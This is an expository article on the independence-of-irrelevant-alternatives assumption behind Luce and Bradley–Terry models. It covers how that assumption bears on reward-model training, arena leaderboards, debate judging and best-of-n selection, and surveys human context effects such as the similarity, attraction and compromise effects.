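# Independence of irrelevant alternatives in preference training, model rankings, debate and answer selection

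## What the independence assumption says

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is, loosely, the condition that whether someone favours A over B, and by how much, should not depend on whether C is also available. Economists, psychologists and voting theorists all use the name, but not always for the same condition. The version that matters most for learning from comparisons comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, whose 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior* dealt with choices that vary from one occasion to the next. Luce's condition concerns the odds of choosing one option over another. If people pick A three times for every two times they pick B, that ratio should stay the same whatever other options are available.

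Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, point out that every logistic regression on choice data implicitly assumes this condition. Most of the methods developers use to train and grade language models on comparisons make the same assumption.

### Four methods that use comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that gives each answer a numerical score for how good it is. To train one, developers have a language model write two or more answers to the same prompt, then have people or another model choose the better answer. They adjust the network until the differences between its scores match those choices as closely as possible. Afterwards they train the language model to write answers that get high scores.

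An arena is a website where a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operator fits one score per model to all the votes and ranks the models by score. Two models can have a specific gap between their scores even if no visitor has compared them directly.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge decides which answer wins. The judge may be a person or a model, and usually knows less about the question than the debaters.

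In best-of-n selection, one model writes n answers to the same prompt. A reward model scores them or a judge reviews them, and the user gets the top-ranked answer.

Two easily confused collections of options matter here. The *option set* contains the options a judge sees together when making one choice or giving one verdict. The *comparison pool* contains all the answers or models whose comparisons go into one fitted set of scores, whether or not anyone saw them side by side. An arena vote has an option set of two, while the comparison pool behind the leaderboard may contain hundreds of models.

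### From constant odds to one score per option

Write P(A, S) for the share of choices that go to A when the option set is S. *Luce independence* is the condition that

P(A, S) / P(B, S) = P(A, T) / P(B, T)

for any two option sets S and T that both contain A and B. Every option needs some chance of winning, or the ratios break down.

Luce's own axiom has a different form, which treats a choice as if it came in two stages. A's share of choices from a large set equals the share that fall in a subset containing A, times A's share when the choice is from that subset alone. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm give both forms, which are equivalent as long as no share is zero.

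The condition looks modest, but it fixes the whole form of the theory. Pick any option as a yardstick, call it R, and give it a strength of 1. Give every other option a strength v equal to its odds against R, so that an option people choose three times as often as R has v = 3. It makes no difference which option set those odds come from, because the condition makes them the same in all of them. Now take any option set S, and add R if it is missing. In the enlarged set the odds of A over B are v(A)/v(B), since each option's share is its strength times R's share. Taking R out again leaves those odds alone, by the same condition. The shares in S have to add up to one, and so

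P(A, S) = v(A) / (the sum of v over all options in S).

This is Luce's 1959 theorem. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) restates it: choices satisfy the axiom exactly when such strengths exist, and the strengths are unique up to multiplication by a constant.

If options A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1, they are chosen 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the time. Without C, the shares of A and B rise to 3/5 and 2/5. If an option of strength 5 replaces C, the shares of A and B are 3/10 and 2/10. The odds of A over B are 1.5 in all three cases. Adding an option reduces every existing option's share by the same proportion, and this part of the theory causes problems later.

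If u is the natural logarithm of v, the formula becomes

P(A, S) = e^u(A) / (the sum of e^u over all options in S).

Economists call this the multinomial logit and machine-learning researchers call it the softmax. For two options it reduces to the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(A beats B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

Each option has one score u, and the log-odds that A beats B equal u(A) − u(B). Reward-model training usually relies on this formula, and arena operators fit it to the votes they collect.

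The Elo ratings of chess, which arenas have borrowed, are the same model in other units:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Here R_A and R_B are the ratings. A gap of 100 points gives odds of 10^(1/4), or about 1.78, a win rate of about 64%. A gap of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or 91%. One unit of log-odds equals about 174 Elo points. A 100-point gap means a 64% win rate anywhere on the scale and for any two models, and only the independence assumption justifies this interpretation for two models that have not been compared directly.

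### What pairwise votes can and cannot test

The *product rule* says that the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. It holds because v(A)/v(C) is v(A)/v(B) times v(B)/v(C). If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, each win rate corresponds to odds of 1.5, so the odds of A over C must be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a win rate of 69%. In Elo terms, two gaps of about 70 points add up to one of about 141. Yellott gives the rule directly in win rates. The product of the two win rates is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the product of the two loss rates is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and A's win rate over C is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16).

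Pairwise votes can violate the product rule. If A beats C in 55% or 85% of a very large number of votes, no three scores can reproduce all three win rates. A cycle, in which C beats A in most votes, violates the same rule more severely.

But the votes can conflict with the Luce formula only if the comparisons form a closed loop. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm discuss "star" designs, common in experimental economics and psychology, which compare every option only with one fixed reference option. A star has no loops, so any results from it fit the formula perfectly. The same is true of an evaluation that compares each new model only with a single baseline. Its operator can always compute consistent scores, so their consistency is not evidence for the assumption.

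Even a complete set of pairwise votes cannot test Luce independence itself. The condition compares the odds of A over B in different option sets, and only one set of two options contains both, so the condition holds trivially. A real test needs at least one larger set, though not necessarily all of them. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm give the case of four options with data from {a, b, c}, {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}. Neither Luce's axiom nor the product rule applies to these data, because no set contains another and the pairs form no loop. The data can still be tested, since the Luce formula implies that if a does better against d than b does, a must also be chosen more often than b from {a, b, c}. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm also prove a general version of the product rule, which multiplies shares around any closed chain of overlapping option sets, and show that choices fit the Luce formula if and only if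 they satisfy this general rule.

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each option has a fixed value plus random noise, and that a person picks whichever option comes out highest. If the noise follows the normal distribution, the win rates for pairs are almost identical to Luce's. If it follows the double exponential distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the match is exact for option sets of every size, as Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley showed. Yellott proved that other distributions also match Luce exactly for pairs, but only the double exponential does once experiments include sets of three. Two theories can therefore predict the same win rates for every pair of answers but different choices when a third is added, so even an excellent Bradley–Terry fit to pairs doesn't guarantee a good fit to longer lists.

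### Debreu's duplicate

Within a year, the economist Gérard Debreu raised the classic objection in his 1960 review of Luce's book. His example used three recordings, one of a Debussy quartet and two of Beethoven's eighth symphony under different conductors. Most people now know it as the red bus and blue bus example, which *Debreu's choice model*, an article in *Theory and Decision*, also uses.

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take the blue bus. The bus company adds a red bus that differs only in its paint, which nobody cares about. The odds are 1 between the car and the blue bus and also between the two buses, so all three options have the same strength. Under Luce independence, each must get 1/3 of the commuters. The car's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 although nobody's taste has changed, and with ten buses in ten colours it would fall to 1/11.

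One would expect the car to keep its half and the two buses to split theirs, at 1/4 each. The odds of car over blue bus would then rise from 1 to 2. The *log-odds shift*, the change in the log of the odds when the option set changes, would be about 0.69, but Luce independence requires it to be zero.

This pattern can arise without any irrationality among the commuters. Suppose half of them rank the car above both buses and the other half rank both buses above the car, with each half evenly split on colour. If everyone always acts on their ranking, the pooled shares are still 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, gets the same shares for a pony and two bicycles, with people whose choice depends mostly on whether they prefer animals or machines. So in any method that pools votes from many raters, the pooled votes can violate Luce independence even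 when every rater follows a fixed ranking.

In this example, every pairwise contest (car against blue bus, car against red bus, and red bus against blue bus) is a tie. The product rule holds exactly, since 1 × 1 = 1. A Bradley–Terry model fits these votes perfectly with three equal scores but gets the three-way choice wrong, and more pairwise votes would not reveal the error.

Replacing the softmax with a different curve would not help either. McFadden's survey includes a result by the psychologist Amos Tversky about every model in which choice shares depend only on one score per option. In such a model, if people choose the car more often than the blue bus when all three options are available, the red bus must do better against the blue bus than against the car. But the red bus gets exactly half in both contests. The difficulty therefore comes from using a single score per option, and a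 model that avoids it needs some information about which options resemble each other. The nested logit includes this information by grouping similar options together.

Duplicates are harmless under the axiom if every option has equally many. Yellott imagines a choice between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then a choice among k identical copies of each. Coffee's total share should be the same in both, and under Luce independence it is. Problems arise when only one option is duplicated. This often happens in AI work, for instance when four of five sampled answers paraphrase each other, or when one developer enters several versions of a model. An option that is almost the same as another in this way is a *near-copy*. Rodríguez, in lecture notes that use a train and the same two buses, writes that whether the other options really are irrelevant "depends very much on the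 nature of the choices".

### Four properties that share a name or get confused

Luce independence is related to a weaker property, *regularity*, and shares a name with a property in voting theory, *Arrow's independence*. The product rule is a fourth property, and a method can satisfy one of the four while failing another.

| Property | Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Luce independence | The odds of A over B are the same in every option set that contains both. | The red bus arrives and the odds of car over blue bus go from 1 to 2. |
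| Regularity | Adding an option never raises the share of an option already there. | A poor third answer arrives and A's share rises from 50% to 55%. |
| Product rule | The odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. | A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, but A beats C only 55% of the time. |
| Arrow's independence | The collective ranking of A and B depends only on how the individuals rank A against B. | Two voters demote C, and the group switches from B to A. |

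Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, credit regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises an existing option's share, to the economists H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak, who stated it in 1960. Luce independence implies regularity, because a new option increases the denominator of the Luce formula and so lowers every existing share. Regularity does not imply Luce independence. Adding the red bus lowers the blue bus's share from 1/2 to 1/4 and leaves the car's at 1/2, which satisfies regularity but violates Luce independence.

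Human choosers violate both Luce independence and regularity. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) trace the history in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*. The similarity effect, in which a new option takes share disproportionately from the options it resembles, contradicted Luce independence in the 1970s. Regularity was contradicted later, by experiments on the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option *raises* the share of an existing one. A failure of regularity is harder to explain, because disagreement among raters can't produce it. If every rater has a fixed ranking, a new option can draw raters away from A but never to it. So if the raters are the same and A's share really has risen, at least some of them must have changed how they choose.

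The product rule concerns only pairs, while regularity compares smaller sets with larger ones, so neither implies the other. If the product rule fails, Luce independence cannot hold over the three options together. The odds within any single set of three always multiply, so if the odds from the three separate pairs do not, no division of choices among A, B and C can match all of them.

Arrow's independence applies to a different problem, in which the list of candidates is fixed and the ballots vary. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn individual rankings into one group ranking, with no randomness. Suppose a rule gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, so B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If the two now put C last, making their ranking B, A, C, then A wins with 8 points to B's 7, even though all five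 voters still rank A and B as they did before.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, any rule based on rankings that satisfies this condition for every possible set of ballots either ignores some unanimous preferences or makes one voter a dictator. Luce independence, by contrast, is easy to satisfy, since any softmax over fixed scores does so. Whether real judges satisfy it is an empirical question.

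## Deciding what should stay fixed when an option is added

An added answer can change a judge's preference between two existing answers, how often a crowd picks each one, or which one a program selects. Each of these can change without the others, so a check must first specify which should stay fixed.

### Verdicts, shares and rankings

The *verdict* level concerns one judge and one prompt. Most judges are not perfectly consistent, so the quantity of interest is the probability that the judge picks A over B, meaning how often it would do so if asked the same question many times. The *share* level concerns the fraction of choices that each option gets from many people, many prompts or both. The *ranking* level covers whatever a program computes from verdicts or shares, such as a leaderboard or the answer a user receives.

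Reward models and arenas both learn from how often one option is preferred to another. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) points out that an arena scores a model across prompts, while a reward model scores an answer given its prompt. Reward training still pools over people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the methods it surveys use only the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one answer to another.

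| Method | Level | What the method holds fixed | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model training | Shares, over annotators, for each prompt | The odds of answer A over answer B, whichever other answers the annotators saw | Similar annotators choose A over B at odds of 1 from a pair and 1.5 from a list of three |
| | Ranking | The order of A's and B's scores when more answers join the comparison pool | A and B change places after developers add paraphrases of B |
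| Arena leaderboard | Shares, over visitors and prompts | One score per model, whoever the opponent is | A's win rate against B differs from the rate that their results against shared opponents imply |
| | Ranking | The order of two models when a third joins | A and B change places although visitors still vote the same way between them |
| Debate | Verdict | The judge's preference between two answers, given the same arguments for each | A judge who favoured A over B favours B once a third debater argues for C |
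| Best-of-n selection | Verdict | The judge's preference between two samples, whichever others are in the list | The judge reverses two samples when the rest of the list changes |
| | Ranking | The winner, when a losing sample drops out | Deleting a losing sample changes the winner |

Some of these cells need no test. A reward model that scores the n samples one at a time receives only the sample it is scoring, so that score cannot depend on the other samples. The human choices used to train it may still have depended on the option set.

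### Steady annotators can produce moving shares

Suppose that half of a group of annotators give strengths of 9, 1 and 1 to answer A, answer B and B2, a near-copy of B. The other half give strengths of 1, 9 and 9. Everyone chooses by the Luce formula, and each pooled share is the average of the two halves' shares:

P(A, S) = ½ · v₁(A) / (the sum of v₁ over S) + ½ · v₂(A) / (the sum of v₂ over S).

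| Annotators and option set | A | B | B2 | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half, pair | 90% | 10% | – | 9 |
| Second half, pair | 10% | 90% | – | 1/9 |
| Everyone, pair | 50% | 50% | – | 1.00 |
| First half, triple | 81.8% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9 |
| Second half, triple | 5.3% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 1/9 |
| Everyone, triple | 43.5% | 28.2% | 28.2% | 1.54 |

The odds of A over B stay the same within each half, but the pooled odds rise from 1 to 1.54, a log-odds shift of 0.43. They rise because A gets most of its support from the first half, where B2 takes few votes, while B gets most of its support from the second half, where B2 takes almost half of B's votes. If the strengths of 9 grew without limit, the pooled odds would approach 2, the value in the red bus example.

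Calculating the odds separately for each half would reveal the cause, as would asking the same annotators to judge both the pair and the triple many times. Someone who saw only the pooled shares might conclude that the third answer had biased the annotators and try to fix this with better instructions, which would not help here.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) calls a mixture like this a soft choice model and lists it among the models that satisfy independence. Each type of annotator taken separately does satisfy it, but the table shows that the pooled shares do not.

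The same arithmetic applies to prompts. If A does well on half the prompts and B and B2 do well on the other half, adding B2 will shift the pooled shares even if every judge obeys Luce independence on every prompt. Something like this may happen with language-model judges. Bakshi and colleagues measured a shift of 0.10 in these judges' shares pooled over prompts, but only 0.03 within prompts.

Adding an option can also shift a model's judgments of individual texts while leaving the average unchanged. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They had it label texts, such as bank customers' messages, for which they knew the correct label. They measured the log-odds of the correct label over the most probable wrong one.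 Adding a label similar to the correct one changed these log-odds by 0.008 on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. On individual texts the typical shift was 0.26 to 0.31, after allowing for random variation between identical calls, but the shifts went in both directions and cancelled out in the average.

Rankings are less sensitive than odds in some ways and more sensitive in others. Adding one label that wasn't a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice on only 5 or 6% of the banking messages. But a fitted ranking can change even when no individual preference does. Halpern and colleagues show that an idealised Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by *Borda score*, the average probability that people prefer an answer to one drawn at random from the comparison pool. This average depends on which answers are in the pool.

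### When the other options carry information

A sensible judge should sometimes respond to an added option, although the shifts discussed so far have looked like faults in the judge or in the pooling. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells the classic example from Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. A restaurant customer orders fish from a menu of steak and fish, then switches to steak when the waiter explains that frog's legs and fried snails are also available.

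The customer doesn't want frog's legs or snails, but only good restaurants serve them, and a mediocre restaurant would ruin a steak. Suppose a good steak is worth 10 to the customer, fish 6 and a bad steak 0. If the chance of a good kitchen is 50%, ordering steak is worth 5 on average, so fish is better. If the longer menu raises that chance to 90%, steak is worth 9. The customer therefore switches from fish to steak when the menu grows, although their tastes haven't changed. This violates both regularity and Luce independence.

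In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a woman accepts an invitation to coffee from a man she has just met. When he adds that they could smoke marijuana instead, she goes home, because she has learned something about him from the extra option.

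In another of Sen's examples, a guest at a party takes a pear because the tray holds only one apple, and it is rude to take the last fruit of its kind. With two apples on the tray, the guest would have taken an apple. Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate this case from the restaurant, where the longer menu helps the customer estimate the steak's quality but doesn't change it. Adding a second apple does change something about the first, which is no longer the last one. Answers have both kinds of property. An answer that gives the wrong date does so in any list, but the shortest answer may not be the shortest after another is added.

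A hurried judge compares two answers to 17 × 24. Answer A confidently gives 418, and answer B gives 408 without explanation. The judge picks A 60% of the time. When answer C is added, which shows the steps (340 + 68 = 408), the judge picks A 10% of the time, B 50% and C 40%. The odds of A over B fall from 1.5 to 0.2, and B's share rises from 40% to 50%, which also violates regularity. But the judge now picks a correct answer 90% of the time, up from 40%. A method that forced the odds back to 1.5 would make the judge favor A over B again, even though A is wrong.

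Some designers of model judges use this effect on purpose. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) covers judges that compare two answers at a time. It describes a reference answer, shown next to the two candidates, as a target for checking correctness that also discourages a preference for long-winded answers. In *Crowd Comparative Reasoning* (2025), the judge sees extra responses to the same instruction, along with judgments of them, before it compares the candidates. In both designs, the judge uses the extra answers but cannot pick them as the winner.

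Sen's argument can be used to excuse any violation, which is a problem for anyone running a check. One could include the menu in the description of each option, as in "an apple from a tray with one apple and ten pears". Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that no choices can then violate a consistency condition, because no option ever appears in two different sets. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) reach a similar result by letting a chooser switch between several preference orderings depending on the menu. They prove that N − 1 orderings are enough to explain any pattern of choices among N options. The restaurant customer needs only two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without, which is part of why that explanation is believable. A claim that an added answer was informative therefore needs evidence other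 than the choices themselves.

### Scores that leave their option set

There is also a strong case for insisting on independence. Reward models score answers that no annotator saw, and people use leaderboard scores to predict the results of comparisons that were never run. For these uses, a score has to mean the same thing outside the option set it came from.

In the arithmetic example, suppose that some annotators see answer C and others don't. The odds of A over B are 0.2 for those who see C and 1.5 for the rest. A single score gap fitted to all the verdicts will imply odds between those values, depending on how many lists included C. Each verdict may have been reasonable given what the annotator could see, but the score partly reflects how the developers assembled the lists. Showing C to everyone as a reference would solve this and keep the better verdicts.

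Rajput and colleagues point out that a log-odds shift of 0.3 can move a reported probability of 0.70 to anywhere from about 0.63 to 0.76. A filter that accepts everything above 0.70 may therefore accept or reject the same option depending on the other options in the list. The researchers advise comparing probabilities only within one option set.

Removing the dependence on other options made Jev less accurate. When the researchers asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option, adding options typically shifted the scores by at most 0.02. But the highest-scoring option was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from the full list. With 128 options, separate questions gave the correct answer 69% of the time, compared with 85% for choosing from the list. The researchers recommend choosing from the full list to pick an answer, and asking separate questions to get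 scores that can be compared across lists. The tests involved assigning labels to texts, and the loss of accuracy could be larger or smaller when judging open-ended answers.

How an output is used afterwards therefore largely determines whether it may depend on the other options. A debate verdict or best-of-n pick that nobody uses again may depend on them if that makes it more accurate, but a reward score or arena score, which is used again, should not.

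### Telling an informative option from a distorting one

Prompts with a known correct answer provide the outside evidence. For each prompt, the judge chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer, both with and without a third answer in view. A kind of added answer is informative if it moves these choices towards the correct answer on average, and distorting if it moves them away or moves them about equally in both directions.

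The judge should be able to read the third answer but not choose it. Otherwise, vote-splitting can be mistaken for learning. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong label, it took votes from the original, so the log-odds of the correct label over the original wrong one rose by about 0.36. That looks like a large improvement, but the correct label's share of the votes fell slightly, from 65.6% to 64.0%.

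The added answers should also resemble the correct answer as often as they resemble its incorrect rival. Labels similar to the rival moved Jev's log-odds towards the correct label by 0.10, while labels similar to the correct one had almost no average effect. A test that added only labels similar to the rival would therefore make added options look helpful. Adding unrelated labels until the list had 255 options moved the log-odds 0.31 against the correct label and reduced accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%.

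Many prompts have no known correct answer. For these, developers can try replacing the third answer with the fact it supposedly revealed, such as "17 × 24 is 408". If the judge's choice between A and B changes in the same way as it did with the third answer, that answer probably carried information, and developers can give the fact to the judge in every comparison. If nobody can name such a fact, treating the change as a distortion is safer.

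## How added options change human choices

Since the 1960s, psychologists and marketing researchers have studied how added options distort choices, mostly using products described by two numbers. Suppose a shop sells beer A for $1.80 a six-pack with a quality rating of 50, and beer B for $2.60 with a rating of 70. Neither beer is better on both price and quality. Adding a third beer can change how often people choose A over B, and the direction of the change depends on the third beer's price and quality. Any such change is called a *context effect*. The three best-known context effects are described below.

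| Effect | Example of a third beer | Its position | Predicted shift | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | $1.90, quality 52 | Close to A and about as good | From A towards B | Holds |
| Attraction | $1.80, quality 40 | Worse than A, but still cheaper than B | From B towards A | Fails |
| Compromise | $1.00, quality 30 | Beyond A, so that A is now in the middle | From B towards A | May hold or fail |

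The beers at $1.90 and $1.00 are both on A's side and both reasonable purchases, but they are predicted to affect A in opposite ways because they are at different distances from it. A beer very close to A competes for the same buyers, while one further away takes fewer of them and makes A look moderate.

### Similar options and elimination by aspects

The red bus, which took all its passengers from the blue bus, was an extreme case of the similarity effect. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) cites a 1963 experiment on choices among very similar gambles, in which the choice shares satisfied regularity but did not follow Luce's proportional rule.

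The best-known explanation comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, in *Elimination by aspects* (1972). Tversky treated each option as a collection of weighted aspects, which are desirable features such as "costs under $2" or, for a written answer, "includes an example". The chooser picks an aspect at random, with heavier aspects more likely, eliminates every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left (*Heuristic Choice Models*, lecture slides). An aspect that all the remaining options share eliminates nothing, so only the aspects on which they differ affect the choice.

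Suppose the options are answer A, answer B and B2, a near-copy of B. A's aspects have a total weight of 3, the aspects that B and B2 share have a weight of 2, and B and B2 each have an aspect of their own with a weight of 0.5. When only A and B are available, A wins 3/5.5 of the time, or about 55%, and the odds of A over B are 1.2.

With B2 in the list, the weights add up to 6 and A wins 3/6 of the time. The aspects shared by B and B2 come up first in 2/6 of choices, which eliminates A, and B and B2 split those choices evenly. Each copy also wins when its own small aspect comes up first, so each ends with 25%. The odds of A over B rise to 2, a log-odds shift of 0.51. Under Luce independence, A's share would have fallen to 37.5%.

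In elimination by aspects, if no two options share an aspect, the first aspect selected leaves only one option, and the choice probabilities follow Luce's formula. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) list the multinomial logit among the theory's special cases. When options do share aspects, an added option tends to draw more choices from the options it resembles. Other models produce a similar effect by giving similar options correlated noise.

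Under elimination by aspects, adding an option never raises an existing option's share, so the model cannot explain the other two effects. *Deviations of rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2020) describes it as an account of the similarity effect only. The similarity effect doesn't prove that anyone chooses by elimination, because pooling annotators with stable but different preferences produces the same pattern.

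### Worse options that help their neighbours

In the attraction effect, the third option is a *decoy*, which people rarely choose but which changes the choice between the other two. One of those two, the *target*, is clearly better than the decoy. The decoy is better than the other, the *competitor*, in at least one respect. Huber and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 153 business students, who chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets, each with two attributes.

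Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9 percentage points on average, although the students chose decoys only 2% of the time. The target's share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, contrary to regularity, the principle that adding an option cannot increase another option's share. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%.

The size of the effect depended on which attributes the decoy was worse on. Decoys that were worse only on the target's weaker attribute raised the target's share by 13 points. If beer A is the target, the $1.80 beer rated 40 is one of these, since it matches A's price but has lower quality. Decoys that were worse only on the target's stronger attribute, like a $2.20 beer rated 50, raised its share by 4 points, and decoys that were worse on both raised it by 8.

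Those figures compare different groups of students. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys, and the target's share of their choices fell from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues suspected that many had repeated their first answers. Annotators who are shown a pair and a triple containing the same answers could do the same.

Simonson and Tversky reported a version with real goods in 1992. When people could choose between six dollars and an elegant pen, 36% took the pen. When a plainer pen was also available, 46% took the elegant one. At most 54% took the money, so the odds of choosing the elegant pen over the money rose from 0.56 to at least 0.85, a log-odds increase of at least 0.41.

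Later experiments often leave out the two-option choice. Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, define the attraction effect by comparing choices from two three-option sets. Both sets contain X and Y, but one adds a decoy that favours X and the other adds a decoy that favours Y. The effect is present if people choose each option more often when the decoy favours it.

This design can reveal a failure of regularity even if people never choose between X and Y alone. In that choice, the two shares would add up to 100%. Under regularity, adding a decoy can't raise either share, so X's share with its own decoy plus Y's share with its own decoy can be at most 100%. In *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, Molter, Thomas and colleagues (2022) had 40 people choose among gambles, one of which the researchers later played for real money.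 The two target shares were 60% and 53%, which add up to 113%, so a decoy must have raised the share of at least one target.

### Options in the middle

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted and found the compromise effect, in which an option gains share when it is in the middle of the range. In one test, students chose between three calculators, where more functions came with a higher risk of repair. The calculator with 16 functions and a 3% risk won 48% of choices when the other two had 8 and 24 functions. It won 26% when the others had 24 and 32, which put it at the end of the range. Across five product categories and 372 students, an option's share averaged 17.5 percentage points larger when it was in the middle, and the difference was statistically significant in 9 of 11 cases.

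These gains do not always violate regularity, because an attractive extreme option also takes choices for itself. Two of Simonson's televisions received 51% and 48% of choices when each was the middle option, for a total of 99%, just within the 100% that regularity allows. With calculator batteries, the extreme option was described but unavailable, and the two middle options received 66% and 60%, for a total of 126%. An option that nobody can choose may therefore still change the choice between the others, which matters for judges who see a reference answer.

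Simonson argued that people who are unsure of their preferences choose the option they can best justify. A middle option is a safe choice when it is unclear which attribute matters more, and an option that is clearly better than a decoy is easy to justify to anyone. To test this, Simonson told some students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for reasons, and promised the others confidentiality.

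The gap between a beer or car's share as the target and its share as the competitor was 17 points larger among students who expected to be evaluated. The compromise effect hardly changed. Requiring annotators to justify their choices might therefore strengthen the attraction effect, although Simonson's students were comparing products, not answers.

The decoys in this experiment had large effects. In the two groups combined, the odds of choosing a $1.90 beer over a $2.80 beer were 0.45 without a decoy, 0.78 with a decoy for the cheaper beer and 0.25 with a decoy for the more expensive one. The decoys shifted the log-odds by 0.55 and −0.60, close in size to the 0.69 shift in the red bus example.

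### Comparing differences and changing scales

A second mechanism is that people compare options on the features that differ. *Heuristic Choice Models* gives the example of someone who values a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome equally, at 1,000 each. If the choice is between Paris and Paris plus a dollar, everyone takes the extra dollar, because the shared features cancel and the comparison is 1 to 0. If the choice is between Rome and Paris plus a dollar, nothing cancels, so the comparison is 1,000 to 1,001 and the choice is still almost 50-50.

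Choices among Paris, Rome and Paris with a dollar violate the product rule. Paris ties with Rome, and Paris with a dollar always beats Paris, so under the rule Paris with a dollar should always beat Rome too. A win rate near 100% can therefore mean either that the winner is much better or that the two options are so alike that a trivial advantage is easy to see.

*The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* (Farmer, Warren and colleagues, 2016) describes how comparing options one attribute at a time could cause the attraction effect. The chooser compares two options on a single attribute, counts a win for the better one, and moves on to another pair or attribute. If a decoy is worse than the target on both attributes, the target gets two wins against it, while the competitor gets one win and one loss. The decoy therefore helps the target more, even if the target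 and competitor tie when compared with each other.

The target's similarity to the decoy may add to this advantage. *Attraction to similar options* (Izakson, Zeevi and Levy, 2020) cites eye-tracking evidence that people spend longer comparing similar options, which would give the target more comparisons that it easily wins. In the paper's own experiments, with 119 people in the final samples, those who more readily saw nearby dots as a group also showed a stronger attraction effect.

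However, adding up ranks can't explain the compromise effect. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) studies a rule that gives each option points for its rank on each attribute. Suppose first place is worth 2 points, second 1 and third 0. With a $2.20 beer rated 40 as the decoy, beer A is first on price and second on quality, for 3 points, while beer B is third on price and first on quality, for 2. Without the decoy, they would tie. A middle option is second on both attributes and gets 2 points, the same total as each extreme, which is first on one attribute and third on the other. Giving one attribute more weight puts one of the extremes ahead, so the middle option can never beat both under this rule. Other models that also rely on simple pairwise comparisons do account for all three effects.

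The third mechanism is a change in the weights or perceived values of the attributes. When only beers A and B are available, B's 20-point advantage in quality spans the whole range. A decoy rated 40 widens the range to 30 points, which may make B's advantage look smaller. Two findings make this simple range explanation doubtful. More extreme decoys, such as a beer rated 30, should have had a larger effect, but Huber and colleagues found that the gain was no greater. Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, found the opposite effect in choices among gambles. People gave more weight to an attribute when its range grew, which would help B in the beer example.

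Some of the attraction effect may come from a reasonable inference, like the restaurant customer's. Huber and colleagues suggested that people might assume every listed option is popular, so a decoy makes the target it resembles look like a common choice. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, tested this explanation with beer, cars and television sets and found support for it. The size of the effect also varied with the similarity of decoy and target, people's prior brand preferences, their product knowledge and how meaningful they found the information.

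### The dispute over robustness

By 2014, dozens of studies had reported the attraction effect, but most had described options as pairs of numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, let people taste drinks or look at photographs of the view from an apartment, and found no attraction effect. They knew of only five earlier studies that had found the effect with less artificial options, including two by Simonson and Tversky, and could not replicate any of them. Yang and Lynn raised similar doubts the same year, after experiments with pictures and verbal descriptions.

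Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect has limits. According to Rath and colleagues, they said it can weaken when people already strongly prefer one of the original options, have trouble noticing that the decoy is worse, differ in how they weight the attributes, or strongly like or dislike the decoy. These are plausible reasons for a null result, but they also considerably narrow the conditions under which the effect should appear. A later experiment with movies avoided all four problems and still found an effect of zero.

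Numbers may matter because they make differences in size easy to see. Brendl et al. (2023), in *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli*, reasoned that pictures might produce the attraction effect only when they show attributes that people perceive as magnitudes, such as length or the number of dots, and not just qualitative ones, such as colour and shape.

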